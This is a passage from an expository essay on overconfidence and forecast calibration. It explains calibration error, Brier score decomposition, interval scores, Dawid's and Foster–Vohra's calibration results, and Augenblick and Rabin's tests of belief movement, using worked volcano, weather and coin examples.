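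Overall, the separate learners were overconfident by 17.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the students who had learned to compare the illnesses. In another experiment, McKenzie added "rather than zymosis" to the question "How confident are you that this patient has puneria?" This reduced the separate learners' overconfidence from 20.9 to 13.8 points and had no significant effect on the other group. But the other group was still overconfident, so neglect of alternatives can't be the only cause.

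The remaining explanation, which Griffin and Tversky propose in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), is that people attend mainly to the strength of evidence (how clearly it favours one side) rather than its weight (how reliable it is). For the coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, three heads in three tosses and 18 heads in 33 both justify a credence of 0.77 in the 60% hypothesis, because heads are ahead by three in each case. But the first result looks much more impressive, so someone who goes by strength will be too confident after three tosses and not confident enough after 33.

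All three explanations fit the studies of one-sided evidence. A person who has heard only the plaintiff lacks information, has thought less about the defendant's case and has heard arguments for only one side. Brenner and colleagues' results favour the strength explanation over simple neglect of what is missing in two ways. Participants who read only the background had less information than those who also heard one side, but gave slightly wider ranges. Everyone with partial information also knew it was partial, so unawareness of the gap can't explain their narrow ranges. But asking participants to evaluate the relative strength of the opposing side greatly reduced the bias in their guesses, as neglect of alternatives would predict.

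McKenzie's experiments distinguish the explanations better because students could see all the patients' symptoms. Neglect of unknowns cannot explain why students gave each illness 80%, or why naming the rival illness changed their answers. It also predicts credences too far above one half for one illness and too far below it for the other. But these students gave each illness 15% when neither fitted the symptoms well, a pattern that only neglect of alternatives predicts directly.

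Other results suggest that neglecting unknowns has a separate effect on confidence. In Study 1 of *Known Unknowns*, 134 students listed reasons for being more or less confident in their answers. How strongly these reasons favoured the chosen answer explained only 2% of the differences in confidence, but this rose to 15% when the analysis also included how much the reasons concerned unknowns. This result is a correlation, and people who already feel unsure may mention more unknowns. Study 2 is stronger evidence because the experimenters decided who would list unknowns. Those who did became less confident without significantly changing their answers.

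The best test of Griffin and Tversky's explanation is whether people are underconfident when a large body of evidence favours one side only slightly. Neglect of unknowns does not predict this, since it makes people too confident. None of the experiments on one-sided arguments tests for this, because removing one side's arguments changes both the strength and the amount of evidence.

Hong and colleagues' results have more than one possible explanation. The students who studied the sheet for five minutes may have overlooked how much they didn't know. Or they may have noticed that a symptom fitted one illness without considering that it fitted others, because the sheet listed each illness with its own symptoms, much as McKenzie's separate learners studied one illness at a time. If so, their confidence in the four possible diagnoses would add up to more than 100%, which could be checked because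 they rated all four.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, but none works for every omission. Walters and colleagues distinguish unknowns that a person would recognize if prompted from those the person doesn't know enough to recognize. An intelligence analyst who forgot to ask whether a country has enriched uranium may remember when asked to list unknowns, but only if the analyst knows that nuclear weapons need it. Similarly, the volcanologist would list groundwater only if she already knew that it could cause tremors. For causes she has never heard of, she needs a colleague who knows more, or a record of how often lists like hers have left out the true cause.

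## What calibration measures detect and what they miss

The volcanologist could check her calibration by recording how often her lists left out the true cause. If she was 90% sure each time that her list was complete, and half the lists were incomplete, she was overconfident by the standard of accuracy. Such checks are the most common way to look for overconfidence in people and machines. But they compare credences with the truth, while the question about the forty eruptions is what credence the evidence supports.

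### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain on each of 100 days. On 50 days she says 80%, and it rains on 35 of them. On the other 50 she says 20%, and it rains on 15. A reliability diagram plots stated probabilities along the bottom and observed frequencies up the side, so her two points are at (0.8, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.3). A calibrated forecaster's points would lie on the diagonal. Hers lie on a flatter line, which usually means the forecasts are too extreme.

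Most agents state many different probabilities, so analysts group similar ones into bins. For bin *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all the forecasts, *p*ₖ the average forecast in it, and *q*ₖ the frequency with which the forecast events happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

calibration error = sum over bins of *w*ₖ × |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

The weather forecaster's error is 0.10, but this figure can miss many problems. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a single wildly wrong forecast may hardly change the error, because it is calculated only from the averages within bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors in the same bin can also cancel. If forecasts of 0.72 come true 62% of the time and an equal number of forecasts of 0.78 come true 88% of the time, a bin containing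 both has an average forecast of 0.75, a frequency of 75% and no measured error.

### The Brier score

The Brier score of a forecast *p* is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Analysts average it over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If rain falls with frequency *q* on the days when an agent says *p*, the average score on those days is

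*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An agent whose credence is *q* therefore expects its best score from stating *q*. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

Averaging over the bins and rearranging, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, splits the score into three parts. With *b* for the overall frequency of rain, or base rate,

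Brier score = sum of *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − sum of *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the agent separates days with a high chance of rain from days with a low one. The last term depends only on the weather. Here are four forecasters who faced the same 100 days:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
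|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Says 70% or 30% on the same days | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Says 100% or 0% on the same days | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The last three can tell wet days from dry ones equally well and differ only in how sure they are. The last is so sure that they do worse than someone who knows nothing about any particular day. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. But resolution doesn't depend on whether the higher forecasts fall on the wetter days. A forecaster who said 20% on the wetter days and 80% on the drier ones would have the same resolution, 0.04, and only the miscalibration term, now 0.25, would show that the forecasts were reversed.

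This division helps in judging a revision. If an agent discovers something real in its old data, its resolution on new cases should rise, whereas confidence without support adds to its miscalibration. Judging by calibration alone can be misleading. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that other researchers had judged best by a measure of calibration error. The method replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin. On images of ten kinds of object, it cut miscalibration to a seventh, but the Brier score more than doubled and the classifiers' error rate rose from about 5% to 11%. On a harder set with 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. A smoother method reduced miscalibration less but kept nearly all the accuracy.

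### A slight preference that becomes certainty

A hypothetical agent faces many problems, each with two possible answers. For each problem, its evidence justifies a credence of 0.55 in the better-supported answer, and across the problems that answer is right 55% of the time. The agent then keeps thinking about each problem, without new evidence, until it is certain.

| | Credence of 0.55 | Certainty |
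|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55% | 55% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| Miscalibration term | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2475 | 0.45 |

A test that only counted correct answers would show no change, because the agent still picks the same answers. The Brier score nearly doubles, and the whole increase is miscalibration. The logarithmic score, another proper score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It would rise from 0.69 to infinity at the first wrong answer.

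Ten problems are usually enough to reveal this agent's overconfidence, since its chance of getting all ten right is about one in 400. Milder overconfidence takes many more problems to detect. If the agent had raised its confidence only from 0.55 to 0.65, its Brier score would have risen from 0.2475 to 0.2575. A calibrated agent that reports 0.65 on a hundred problems will usually get between 56 and 74 right. An agent that reports 0.65 but is right only 55% of the time has a 46% chance of getting 56 or more right, so a test of a hundred problems would fail to detect its overconfidence almost half the time. A test of a thousand would almost always detect it.

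### Intervals that are too narrow

When an agent estimates a quantity, it can give a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. Coverage is the proportion of such ranges that do contain it:

coverage = intervals that contain the true value / all intervals

Suppose an agent's estimates have errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its 95% intervals should extend 1.96σ on either side of each estimate. If it counts its data ten times, its estimates stay the same but it divides the standard deviation by √10, so the intervals extend only 0.62σ each way and contain the truth 46% of the time. Counting the data twice would give a coverage of 83%, and counting them a hundred times would give 16%. Over twenty intervals, an agent that counts its data ten times should expect about eleven misses instead of about one.

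Forecasts of single events would hardly reveal that an agent has counted its data repeatedly. Suppose two agents see ten tosses of each coin in a collection with evenly spread biases, then forecast each coin's next toss. One counts the tosses once, and the other counts them ten times. After seven heads, the first gives heads a probability of 0.67 and the second gives 0.70. Over the whole collection, their Brier scores are 0.181 and 0.183, and it would take roughly 900 coins to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. Counting data repeatedly mainly makes an estimate too resistant to change, and a forecast of one toss depends far more on the estimate itself than on how easily it would shift.

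Good coverage does not guarantee useful intervals. An agent could achieve 95% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval nineteen times in twenty and a tiny one the other time. Statisticians therefore also use an interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end. An agent that counts its data once has an average score of 4.7σ, while one that counts the same data ten times averages 14.3σ. The second agent's intervals are narrower, but the increase in its penalties is much larger than the reduction in width.

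### Small samples and the choice of bins

Chance alone produces some calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes 100 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins, luck will make the observed frequencies differ from the stated probabilities, and the expected calibration error will be about 0.10. With 10,000 forecasts it falls to about 0.01. A researcher running a small study could easily mistake this agent for an overconfident one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often, and that analysts can subtract an estimate of the part due to chance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias fades as the data grow, provided the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of forecasts.

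Removing the bins doesn't help if every forecast is different, because each forecast then forms its own group, with an observed event frequency of either 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the decomposition of the Brier score is then trivial, with miscalibration equal to the entire score.

The choice of bins can also change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the three looked drastically different. Their remedy derives the bins from the data, assuming that rain does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. It orders the forecasts and merges neighbours wherever the frequency of rain would otherwise fall. For one forecasting system, it merged all the forecasts between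 17% and 38%, which were followed by rain 12.5% of the time. The next group ran from 40% to 81%, with rain 48% of the time.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also add a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would typically stray by chance. The band assumes that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable. Ten-year forecasts for one volcano, renewed every year, badly violate this assumption because they overlap. A single quiet decade can make many of them wrong together, so forty forecasts may contain little more information than four.

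### Scoring a learner that keeps changing

A learner that revises its hypotheses every month is in effect a new forecaster after each revision, so a single score for the year would average over twelve forecasters. The solution is to score the learner as it goes along. It states a probability for the next event, someone records this before the outcome is known, and the learner may then use the outcome in its next forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid named this the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". His earlier paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), studies a weather forecaster who works this way, using everything up to today to forecast tomorrow's weather.

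The scorer must never use data the learner was fitted to. The quartic curve that passed through all five eruptions would have scored perfectly on those five. The same rule applies to data used to choose between versions of the learner or to recalibrate it, since recalibration also fits a hypothesis to old outcomes.

To judge a revision, the scorer keeps a copy of the learner from just before it and has the old and new versions forecast the same future events. For example, 100 volcanologists, each studying a different volcano, might all give a credence of 0.6 to an eruption within ten years, then spend a winter reworking their theories. If they all end at 0.9 and 60 of the volcanoes erupt, the old credences score 0.24 and the new ones 0.33, where lower is better, so the winter's work made the forecasts worse. If instead half of them end at 0.9 and half at 0.3, and 45 volcanoes in the first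 group and 15 in the second erupt, the total is still 60, but the score improves from 0.24 to 0.15. All of that improvement is better resolution, because the volcanologists found something in their old records that helped them distinguish the volcanoes more likely to erupt from the others.

A single volcanologist who raises her credence in an eruption from 0.6 to 0.9 can learn much less from her one outcome. If the volcano erupts, the change improves her Brier score from 0.16 to 0.01, and if it doesn't, the change worsens her score from 0.36 to 0.81. If 0.6 was the right credence, there is a 60% chance that the outcome will make the unjustified increase look correct. She would learn more by forecasting many smaller events, such as next month's tremors.

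It is even more important that both versions forecast the same events when conditions change. If rain goes from falling on 50% of days to 10%, the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate improves from 0.25 to 0.09 without any gain in skill. A learner that happened to revise its hypotheses when the weather changed might get credit for this improvement.

Pooling can also hide a change. A learner that assigns 80% confidence to every claim throughout the year looks calibrated if 95% of its claims come true in the first half and 65% in the second. Scoring each half separately reveals the error but leaves fewer forecasts in each group. An analyst may score any set of forecasts, such as those about one subject or those that follow a rainy day, but must decide whether to include each forecast before its outcome is known. Choosing afterwards can produce any result. For example, even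 the best forecaster looks overconfident if the analyst scores only the forecasts that proved wrong.

### Beliefs that no outcome can score

Many beliefs are never checked against an outcome. For example, nobody learned whether any of the sixty unlabelled cases was *a* or *b*. The agent that counted its imputed cases as observed gave its estimate of the share of *a* half the standard deviation it should have had. Over many such problems, its 95% intervals would contain the true share only about two-thirds of the time. But records that never separate *a* from *b* cannot reveal this overconfidence, and the agent's forecasts of how often *c* occurs might be perfectly calibrated.

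Beliefs that make no difference to what anyone will observe may be the worst supported of all, because no experience corrects them. If two hypotheses about the magma give the same probabilities to every eruption and tremor that anyone will ever record, every score on those events will be the same for both. An agent could therefore be certain of either hypothesis without getting a worse score.

Even when outcomes bear on a hypothesis, they may reveal little about an excessive credence in it. The agent that considered only the hypotheses that a coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time usually became almost certain of one of them, although the coin was fair. Its forecasts for single tosses then stayed close to 40% or 60%, so its Brier score was about 0.26, compared with 0.25 for someone who knew the coin was fair. The score assessed the toss forecasts and did not directly include the agent's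 credence of more than 0.99 in a false hypothesis.

Sometimes it is possible to uncover part of what was hidden. Someone could identify twenty of the sixty cases and score the agent's beliefs about them. The twenty would have to be a random selection, because the cases that are easiest to identify may differ from the rest. Statisticians can also run a learning procedure on simulated data, where they know the hidden values and can check the coverage of its intervals. This tests the procedure only in worlds like the simulated ones, and an agent whose model leaves out the true hypothesis may do well in simulations from that same model. (Tests of how credences move need no outcomes at all.)

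### Calibration without understanding

A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can say 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated. Dawid gives this case as a reason why calibration alone does not make forecasts good. The Brier score also rewards resolution, which this forecaster lacks, so anyone with useful knowledge will score better. But having little knowledge is different from being overconfident. An agent whose only evidence is the base rate should state the base rate, and should keep stating it if it learns nothing from reworking its theories.

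*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes another way to be calibrated without knowledge. Suppose an adversary controls the weather and wants the forecaster to look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can make the forecasts badly wrong by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But if the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, and the adversary must settle the weather before seeing the pick, the forecaster can get as close to calibration as desired, whatever the weather.

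The proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who tries to keep the calibration error small, and an adversary, who chooses the weather. The forecasts have to be multiples of some small fraction, such as 1%. If the adversary had to announce a strategy in advance, possibly a random one, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest 1%. In a long game, this would almost certainly give a small error. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that in a finite game of this kind, with random strategies allowed, neither player gains by hearing the other's strategy first. So the forecaster must also have a random strategy that works without any announcement. This strategy uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so it requires no knowledge of meteorology.

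Stricter checks do not fully solve the problem. Suppose two dry days alternate with two wet ones forever, and a forecaster always says 50%. The forecasts are calibrated overall and on odd and even days separately, but they fail a check of the days that follow two dry days, which are always wet. An analyst could add this check and many others, but Foster and Vohra report that a random strategy can eventually pass any list of such checks that someone can write out one after another. They also describe Alvaro Sandroni's proof that if a test reaches a verdict in a finite time and will probably pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it too.

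Comparing forecasters is more effective. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, someone who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who correctly alternates between 90% for wet days and 10% for dry days is miscalibrated but scores 0.01. Foster and Vohra recommend proper scores for such comparisons, though not for deciding whether a single forecaster knows the truth. They also describe Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's test, which checks whether each forecaster stays calibrated on the days when a rival makes a particular forecast. An ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used limits on computation to design a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which they thought no efficient method could do.

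These results matter most for an agent that adjusts its forecasts to look calibrated. If an agent simply states its credences, good calibration is still some evidence in its favour. The ignorant forecaster's probabilities do match the frequencies, but that cannot show whether the forecaster understands the weather or whether anyone should believe its explanation of it.

### Certain of one's own calibration

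Dawid's 1982 paper is best known for a theorem about Bayesians' confidence in their own calibration. Suppose a Bayesian forecasts a series of events, learning each outcome before making the next forecast, and an analyst selects some of the forecasts, deciding on each before its outcome. The Bayesian must be certain that, if the selection goes on forever, the difference between the average selected forecast and the observed frequency of those events will shrink to zero. The proof uses the martingale property, which here means that the expected difference between each outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and its forecast is zero given everything the Bayesian knows at the time. In a long series, these differences should therefore average out to zero.

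Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback, a Bayesian who regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also seem independent. Tosses of a single misprinted coin are not independent, so a mismatch between forecast and observed frequency is certain in advance.

Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and after several years 80% of the maximums have been higher. Naming higher temperatures would be the common-sense correction, but a Bayesian's forecast for tomorrow already takes the whole record into account, so the Bayesian must put the 80% down to bad luck. Correcting the forecast would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid concluded that people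 should treat their own probabilities as they would an untested forecasting machine and replace them when they keep failing, even though this breaks the Bayesian rules.

The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem in a published comment but found its conclusion reasonable. The forecaster in the theorem has decided in advance how to respond to every possible observation and scientific discovery, which no human being could do, and has no obvious reason to change that plan when one of the foreseen records occurs. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record contradicts the forecaster's certainty, which applies only to the infinite series. A Bayesian who gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.5 still expects, with a probability of about 3.5%, that fewer than 40 or more than 60 of them will happen.

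A Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run, and the philosopher Gordon Belot thinks this certainty is a defect in Bayesianism itself. Oakes (1985) had already proved that no prior can guarantee calibration on every possible series. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot goes further and argues that each forecaster fails on most series, in a topological sense of "most". Suppose two players build an endless record of snowy and snowless days by taking turns to add as many days as they like. Topologists regard a set of records as negligibly small if the second player has a strategy for keeping the finished record out of it. Here, the second player can add a snowy day whenever the forecast is below 50% and a snowless day otherwise, continuing until the average error is large. Repeating this at every turn ensures that the forecasts are never calibrated in the long run. The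 set of records on which a given forecaster is calibrated is therefore negligible, yet a Bayesian is certain that the actual record belongs to it. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot complains that this makes a kind of arrogance compulsory.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that the topological standard is the immodest one. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1. By Belot's standard, the set of all such series is negligible too, and in a typical series the running proportion of heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. An agent that gave probability 1 to what is typical by this standard would be sure of these swings, and no record of steady proportions could change its mind.

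This reply undermines the claim that a modest agent should expect failure, but it doesn't make a Bayesian's certainty trustworthy. Some later work addresses the related question of when Bayesians converge on the truth. *Pride and Probability* (2024) finds kinds of problem for which convergence is typical in the topological sense, and shows that sufficiently complex kinds always include problems for which convergence is not typical. Gong et al. (2021) show that credences other philosophers had proposed as more modest can make an agent certain of a false hypothesis.

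A more practical result in Dawid's paper may matter more for measuring confidence. If the agent's hypotheses include the true one, its prior does not rule it out, and the data can identify it, then under mild conditions its forecasts will in fact become calibrated. An agent without the true hypothesis is just as certain that its forecasts will become calibrated, as the agent with the two false hypotheses about the coin would have been. The agent's certainty is therefore not evidence that it is calibrated, and someone has to compare its forecasts with the outcomes.

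### When rational people are miscalibrated

Psychologists often treat miscalibration as evidence of irrationality, and Dorst asks when this is justified. Suppose Calvin was 80% sure of each of fifty answers on a geography test, and 70% of them were right. This suggests that his evidence justified less than 80% confidence, provided two conditions hold. The first, deference, is that if we learned the average credence his evidence justified, we would adopt it ourselves. The second, independence, is that once we knew that average, learning whether some of his answers were right would not change our opinion of the others. In Dorst's worked example, we start with a credence of 37.5% that Calvin is substantially overconfident, meaning that his evidence justified an average credence below 75%. Learning that 70% of his answers were right raises our credence that he is substantially overconfident to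 78%.

Deference fails when we know something that Calvin did not. Suppose we also learn that only half of all his answers on the test were right, including those he was less sure of. He probably had bad luck or misleading evidence, so we should expect even well-justified answers to have done worse than usual. If this lowers the share we expect to be right by ten percentage points, then 70% is what we would expect of a rational Calvin. Our credence that he is substantially overconfident falls from 37.5% to 22%.

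Dorst uses this to reinterpret the hard–easy effect, the finding that people seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. He simulated a person who knows the exact bias of every coin and predicts how each will land. This person's average confidence was 72.7% in tests where 60% of the predictions happened to come true, and 77% in tests where 90% did. The person could not have known which tests would go badly, so some mismatch between confidence and accuracy was inevitable.

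He also asked 200 Americans which of two large US cities had more people:

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (fewer than 75% answered correctly) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy (more than 75% answered correctly) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

Dawid's condition explains part of this pattern. An analyst who sorts questions by how many people got them right chooses the groups after seeing the outcomes, so a calibrated person may well look miscalibrated in both groups. Scoring all the questions together avoids this. But people were still overconfident by about 12 points on the full set, and luck alone poorly explains the size of the gap. Among eight million simulated runs, only 183 had 51.5% or fewer correct answers, while the real hard questions had 45.2%. Dorst came closer to matching the results by adding random errors of judgment and assuming that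 a person's evidence about a whole subject can be misleading. He thought of applying the misleading-evidence model only after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

Dorst suggests that a similar argument may apply to intervals. A 90% interval corresponds to being 95% sure of each end. His simulations imply that, on hard tests, at most 75% of the claims a rational person is 95% sure of would be true. Each end would then be wrong at least a quarter of the time, and since both ends cannot be wrong at once, the interval would miss at least half the time. A 50% miss rate is therefore compatible with rationality on a test that turned out to be hard. The argument does not explain a similar rate over many subjects selected in advance, unless people's evidence is misleading about most of them.

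Dorst concludes that calibration scores are a good guide to improving future judgments but a poor guide to how rational past ones were. Comparing a learner before and after a revision avoids much of this difficulty, because both versions have the same evidence, and if it is misleading, it affects both. If the revised version is much more confident but no better at telling true claims from false ones, and its score on the same events is worse, the revision is probably the cause.

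An improved score is harder to interpret. Suppose an overcautious agent holds a credence of 0.55 in claims for which its evidence justifies 0.7, and 70% of the claims are true. If it raises its credence to 0.7 merely because it has gone over the same thoughts again, its Brier score improves from 0.2325 to 0.21. The evidence supports the new credence, but the agent's method would have raised its confidence just as much if 0.55 had been right.

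## Tests of how beliefs move

Some tests use the martingale property to judge changes of belief without knowing whether the beliefs are true. Scoring the 100 volcanologists' credences meant waiting ten years to see which volcanoes erupted. But if all 100 volcanologists went from 0.6 to 0.9 over one winter, an onlooker could tell in the spring that something was wrong, because the rises and falls should have balanced, as they did when half the group ended at 0.9 and half at 0.3.

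### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin compare a credence's movement with the reduction in its uncertainty. When a credence changes from *p* to *q*, its movement is (*q* − *p*)². Its uncertainty, measured as before by *p*(1 − *p*), falls by *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). Over several changes, the movements add up, while the total reduction in uncertainty depends only on the first and last credences. A credence that changes a lot and then returns to its starting point therefore has a lot of movement but no net reduction in uncertainty.

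For a Bayesian, the two quantities must be equal on average. Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The agent already knows *p*, so 2*p* − 1 is fixed, and by the martingale property *p* − *q* is zero on average. The difference is therefore zero on average for one change, and so for any series of changes. The proof holds for any kind of evidence the agent receives.

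In Augenblick and Rabin's example, an agent watches two fair coins land one after the other. Its credence that both will land heads starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 1/2, and the second coin then takes it to 1 or 0. Either way, the movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in credence, is (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and always ends at 0, so it also falls by 3/16.

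To apply the test, an analyst collects many changes of belief and divides the average movement by the average reduction in uncertainty. The ratio should be close to 1 for Bayesians, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. If all the volcanologists go from 0.6 to 0.9, the movement is 0.09 and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.15, so the ratio is 0.6. If half go to 0.9 and half to 0.3, both averages are 0.09, so the ratio is 1.

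A single history can show too much movement. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 1/4. Because movement is never negative, this average means it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. With a longer proof, Augenblick and Rabin lower the threshold from 5 to about 2.07. An agent whose credence swings eight times between 0.25 and 0.75 before it learns the truth exceeds that. No single history can show too little movement, because a Bayesian's credence may rise in tiny steps, as it did for the politician who kept avoiding gaffes.

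### Certainty reached with too little movement

The agent that thought its way from 0.55 to certainty has a movement of 0.45² = 0.2025 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. One such case doesn't show that the agent isn't Bayesian, because 55% of the time a Bayesian that learns the answer will also go from 0.55 to 1. The rest of the time it will go to 0, with a movement of 0.3025, which raises its average movement to 0.2475, the same as its uncertainty reduction. The agent that always ends up certain of the answer it first favoured never makes these larger moves, so over many cases its average movement is smaller than its average uncertainty reduction.

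There is about a one in 400 chance that a Bayesian would, on ten problems in a row, become certain of the answer it had favoured. The overconfident agent would have the same chance of getting all ten right and so escaping detection by scoring. The movement test therefore needs about as many problems as scoring does, but nobody has to know the answers.

Recording the agent's credence more often makes the shortfall look larger. If the credence climbs from 0.55 to 1 in ten equal steps, its movement is only 0.02, while the uncertainty reduction stays the same. The larger shortfall is no stronger evidence of a fault, since a Bayesian whose credence could fall to 0 at every step could make the same climb 55% of the time. An ordinary significance test on many such small steps could wrongly reject the hypothesis that this agent is Bayesian. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using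 such a test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take fifteen single jumps from 0.55 to 1.

### Changes the test cannot detect

At a credence of 0.5, the factor 2*p* − 1 is zero, so movement and uncertainty reduction are equal whatever the next credence is. A jump from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, has a movement of 0.0625 and reduces uncertainty by 0.0625, from 0.25 to 0.1875. If a thousand credences all made this jump, the test would not detect a problem, although Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that this clearly violates the martingale property. The average change would reveal the violation, because it should be zero and is 0.25.

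That simple average fails to detect the agent that keeps strengthening whichever opinion it has after a random disturbance tips it away from 0.5, because its rises and falls cancel out across cases. Measuring its credence only at the start and the end would also give equal movement and uncertainty reduction. With intermediate measurements, its movement on the way from 0.5 through 0.6 to 0.998 adds up to about 0.06, while its uncertainty falls by about 0.25.

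Random changes can also pass the test from other starting points. If each volcanologist had tossed a coin to choose between 0.9 and 0.3, the averages would be the same as if they had all learned something from their records. Only the eruptions, or the volcanologists' later changes of mind, could distinguish the two cases. An agent that ignores all evidence and never changes its credence also passes, because its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero.

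### Which biases cause excess and which cause shortfall

Augenblick and Rabin model four biases by changing the weights in Bayes's theorem:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

A Bayesian has α = β = 1. An agent with α below 1 gives too little weight to its earlier opinion, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. An agent with α above 1 gives that opinion too much weight, a form of confirmation bias. An agent overreacts to evidence if β is above 1 and underreacts if β is below 1.

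Suppose an agent correctly starts with a credence of 0.2 and receives a report that is right 80% of the time. The table uses Augenblick and Rabin's values, in which each bias halves or doubles one of the weights. The averages account for 32% of reports favouring the claim.

| Agent | Credence after an unfavourable report | Credence after a favourable report | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction |
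|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.098 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Base-rate neglect and overreaction produce excess movement, while confirmation bias and underreaction produce a shortfall. A shortfall alone doesn't show that an agent is too confident, because an agent who underreacts is too hesitant. Only confirmation bias combines less movement than a Bayesian's with more certainty. Base-rate neglect combines more movement with less certainty. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* that it can make people overreact to news and still leave their beliefs too moderate on average.

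Confirmation bias can be hard to see in a history that ends with the agent learning the truth. In simulations of such histories, an α of 0.85 raised the ratio to 1.66, but an α of 1.15 lowered it only to 0.87, and an α of 1.25 gave 0.90. This is because an agent that was confidently wrong has to make a very large move when it learns the truth. For example, if the agent that always goes from 0.55 to 1 then learns the answers, 45% of its credences fall from 1 to 0, which adds 0.45 to its average movement. Its movement over the whole history is then 0.65 against an uncertainty reduction of 0.25, which turns the earlier shortfall into a large excess. To find confidence gained without evidence, an analyst has to look at the period when the agent gained it and leave out the final answers.

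### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their forecasts at any time. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin had added the actual outcome to the end of each forecast history, but this does not explain the excess, which was 32% without the outcomes. Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, its correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

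The baseball website Fangraphs calculates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams won from similar positions. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. One possible reason is that the algorithm doesn't account for how a team reached its position. If a team always wins when it leads 2–0 but wins only 75% of the time when it leads 2–1, the algorithm will drop from 100% to 75% when the other team scores, although the history of the game provides more information than the current score.

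Augenblick and Rabin note that the algorithm is nevertheless well calibrated. Calibration measures how forecasts compare with outcomes, not how forecasts change over time. In an extreme case, someone remembers only the latest of many signals, each of which is right 75% of the time. Their credence keeps switching between 0.75 and 0.25 as signals arrive, so movement grows without limit. Yet the claims they give a credence of 0.75 are true 75% of the time.

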